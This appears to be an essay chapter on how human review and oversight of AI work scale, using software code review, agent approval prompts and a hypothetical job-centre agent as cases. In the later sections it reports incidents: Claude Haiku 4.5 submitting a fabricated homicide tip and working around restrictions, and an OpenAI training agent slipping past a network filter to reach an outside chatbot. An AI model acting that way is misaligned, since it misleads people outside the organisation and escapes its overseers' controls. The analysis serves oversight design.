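*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used one company's records to study how faster output affected the people who had to review it. The study followed 802 software developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed code changes per developer. The company reached the goal ten months later, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

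Because the workforce had also grown, the total number of changes was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025. The number of human reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each had about twice as many changes to handle. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%. They left written comments on 21%, down from 39%, and approved about half without comment, as before.

Percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. The next table converts them into numbers, starting from 100 changes.

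| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All code changes | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| With no review by a person | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

Reviewers at this company did not neglect AI-written changes in particular. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review. The AI-written changes also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also reports that Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code in 278,790 review conversations. So people who did review AI-written code often put in more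 effort, but much more code needed reviewing.

Broader data show a similar loss of coverage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed code changes per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces. Comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half from early 2024 for both kinds of change. Undetected AI use may partly explain the fall in the supposedly human-written group. In a small sample from May and June 2026, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44.3% of 230 completed agent-written changes had no human reviewer.

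Many organisations respond by using AI to review as well. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a survey with about 1,000 responses on the use of AI for review, found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more changes. The survey cannot show cause and effect, and interviews suggested that developers turn to AI reviewers because they are already overloaded, which could hide a benefit.

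### Why stable quality is hard to interpret

The loss of human review did not obviously reduce quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones already in use fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to fix a bug than to add a new feature.

One possible explanation is that much of the earlier review had never caught serious mistakes, so the company lost little by doing less of it. Another is that the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. The measures may also be too crude, because developers will not revert a change if nobody has noticed its fault, and they may repair a known fault without reverting the change. He and his colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out defects, incidents or code that will be hard to maintain.

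A job centre would have even weaker evidence of mistakes than a software team, because someone usually complains when faulty code crashes a program, but a person who never heard about a suitable course has no reason to complain. If a service doubled the number of plans its counsellors approved and appeals did not increase, it would therefore still know little about the quality of those plans. It would have to audit a random sample of plans from before and after the change.

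Incentives can make the problem worse. The company's target counted completed changes regardless of how well they were reviewed, so raising an objection delayed progress towards it. The study did not test whether this influenced reviewers. A service that sets a target for completed plans should also set one for the share that receive a proper review.

Holding counsellors responsible for letters that a language model drafted can also be unfair. A reviewer who follows a recommendation has some cover because everyone can see that they followed it. But a drafted letter goes out under the counsellor's name, and its reader may assume that the counsellor wrote every word. That could encourage careful checking if there were time for it. A service that allows two minutes per letter makes the counsellor answer for text they had no chance to check. If the service kept the original draft and recorded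 the time allowed, a manager could see whether the counsellor or the workload was at fault.

### Approving an agent's actions

The most direct way to supervise an agent is to approve each action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks for this approval unless the user changes the settings. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, users approve 93% of its requests. Like a counsellor's override rate, this figure alone does not show whether users assessed the requests.

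In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users watch the work and step in when needed instead of approving everything in advance. The technology site The Decoder is more sceptical, noting that these users give the AI more freedom without intervening much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, which show how often people interrupted but not whether they did so at the right moments. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed all along from those who gave up earlier.

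Approving every step is impractical for long tasks. If Marta's agent takes 200 actions and her counsellor spends 15 seconds on each, the approvals take 50 minutes, probably longer than arranging the course by hand. The counsellor will soon start to click without reading, or switch the requests off. In data from Anthropic's other customers, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where a mistake may be hardest to spot.

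A designer can keep approval manageable by requiring it only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to Marta's agent, the counsellor would have to approve one or two of its 200 actions and could spend several minutes on each. The share would probably be higher in a job centre, where an agent has more contact with outsiders. Anthropic also assessed these actions one at a time, so its estimate doesn't account for harmless-looking actions that do damage in combination.

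The service could also let software decide which actions need approval. The programmer Simon Willison agreed in August 2026 that Anthropic's version of this, called auto mode, was better than constant requests, because people who have to click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention. But he said auto mode would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. A service can rely less on such screening if it withholds powers the agent does not need, such as the power to cancel benefit payments, so that the agent cannot use them by mistake even if a reviewer approves.

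### The limits of review after the fact

An agent's mistake may reach someone outside the organisation before anyone has looked at it, unlike a wrong category in a job centre's records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several such mistakes, some involving websites of US federal, state and local agencies.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a false tip through the police form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

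The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it among submissions marked as spam, which no investigator had received. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the incidents it found as minimal.

The review eventually found the tip, and the company disclosed it, but an unrelated spam filter had prevented the harm. If a detective had spent August looking for the supposed witness, the October report would have come too late to save that time. Review after the fact can improve the next test, but it protects the people affected only if it happens before they act on the mistake.

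A person who saw the message before it went out would probably have stopped it at once. They would not have needed to know anything about the case, because a language model cannot have seen anyone near a crime scene. Sending the message was a rare, outward-facing action, the kind for which approval is worth the interruption.

The incident also shows how hard it is to write complete limits. The instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny reports that they did not rule out submitting forms. Even a clear instruction is not always enough. Fortune describes another case in which the model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before doing so. Anthropic says most of the incidents involved the model working around a restriction when it could not complete a task. A service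 should therefore enforce its most important limits through the agent's access rights as well as its instructions. Anthropic did something similar when it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Scale is another obstacle. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes an earlier search for models that had reached the open internet during tests. At one minute per transcript, reading them all would take about 5,000 people a year. Software has to do the first pass, but even a filter that wrongly flagged only one transcript in 10,000 would leave people some 48,000 false alarms to read. At ten minutes each, that would take five people a year.

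### Stopping a running system

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to halt it in a safe state. Job centres offer almost no evidence on this power, but AI companies have begun to publish some figures.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to public release, including a central system for tracking and stopping models running on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts output if the system itself fails, a sensible default because a fault then cannot leave models running without a working stop.

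The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to intervene. The time that matters to anyone affected is longer:

$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{halt}}$$

An incident on 20 September 2026 shows the difference. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent in training found a gap in the network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. It is unclear how much of that time they spent deciding and how much trying to stop it.

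Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds. It could take more than 900 actions in the roughly 162 minutes between the first successful question and the end of the run. If staff had decided to stop it as soon as they acknowledged the alert, and the halt had taken 35 seconds, it could have taken about 90. Nearly all of those would have come before the decision, so earlier detection would reduce the number much more than a faster halt would.

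A service can reduce the time a decision takes by changing what happens if nobody decides. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, describes a rule under which work pauses unless staff can show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. Counsellors in Poland had to justify disagreeing with the system, whereas this rule makes staff justify letting the system continue, so a cautious employee does not have to defend a pause. The drawbacks are that work is lost whenever an alert is false and that monitoring uses computing power, which OpenAI puts at about 20% of the amount being monitored.

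These figures are for a developer's own research computers, and a job centre that uses an agent would need its own way to stop it. The job centre would also have to define a safe state for the agent to stop in. If Marta's agent has cancelled her place on one course and not yet booked the next, an immediate halt leaves her with neither. If the agent instead books the new place before cancelling the old one, it can stop at any point without harming her. An inspector can test this by halting the agent at random moments in a trial run, checking the state of Marta's record, and timing every stage from the first wrong action to the last.

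### Whether reviewers will matter less

One view is that human reviewers will have less to add as AI systems improve. The error condition supports this view, because a reviewer who helps with a weak system can do harm with a strong one, and so does some evidence from programming. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of reverted work did not rise when people reviewed less of it.

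This argument is strongest for a narrow task whose result can be measured soon afterwards. If tests show that software catches more wrong dates than counsellors do, the service should let the software check the dates. The argument is weaker where people disagree about the aim. Making a model more accurate does not settle how a service should weigh need against benefit, and Marta may still want a person who can hear her objection and change the decision.

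A more accurate service can also make more mistakes if it handles more cases. If a service issues 1,000 plans a month and 5% contain serious errors, 50 plans are seriously flawed. If a language model cuts that rate to 0.5% but the service now issues 20,000 plans a month, the number rises to 100. Each error may also do more harm, because organisations tend to give more powers to systems they trust.

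The other view is that the reviewer's task will move from checking each output to setting limits, sampling results and handling exceptions. Anthropic similarly argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and track the code that nobody reads any more.

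This view fits the evidence better, but it has weaknesses. Limits can have gaps, as the police form showed, and random samples can easily miss rare harm. If the service reads 300 of its 20,000 plans and finds no serious error, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 200 serious errors in a month. A service should therefore read every plan of the kinds that could do the most harm, such as those that threaten a sanction, and randomly sample the rest.

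Exceptions are useful only if something brings them to a person's attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and did so more often than users interrupted it. That is encouraging, but Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. A service should add its own triggers that do not depend on the agent recognising a problem. For Marta, these could include any objection she makes, any change to her benefits and any plan that differs from what her counsellor wrote down after the interview.

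People also need enough time to deal with the exceptions. If 2% of 20,000 monthly plans need a counsellor's attention and each takes 20 minutes, the service needs about 133 hours of work a month, close to one full-time employee. If the share is 10%, it needs about five employees. A service that plans to pay for a language model by cutting counsellors' hours should measure this share in a trial before deciding how many to cut.
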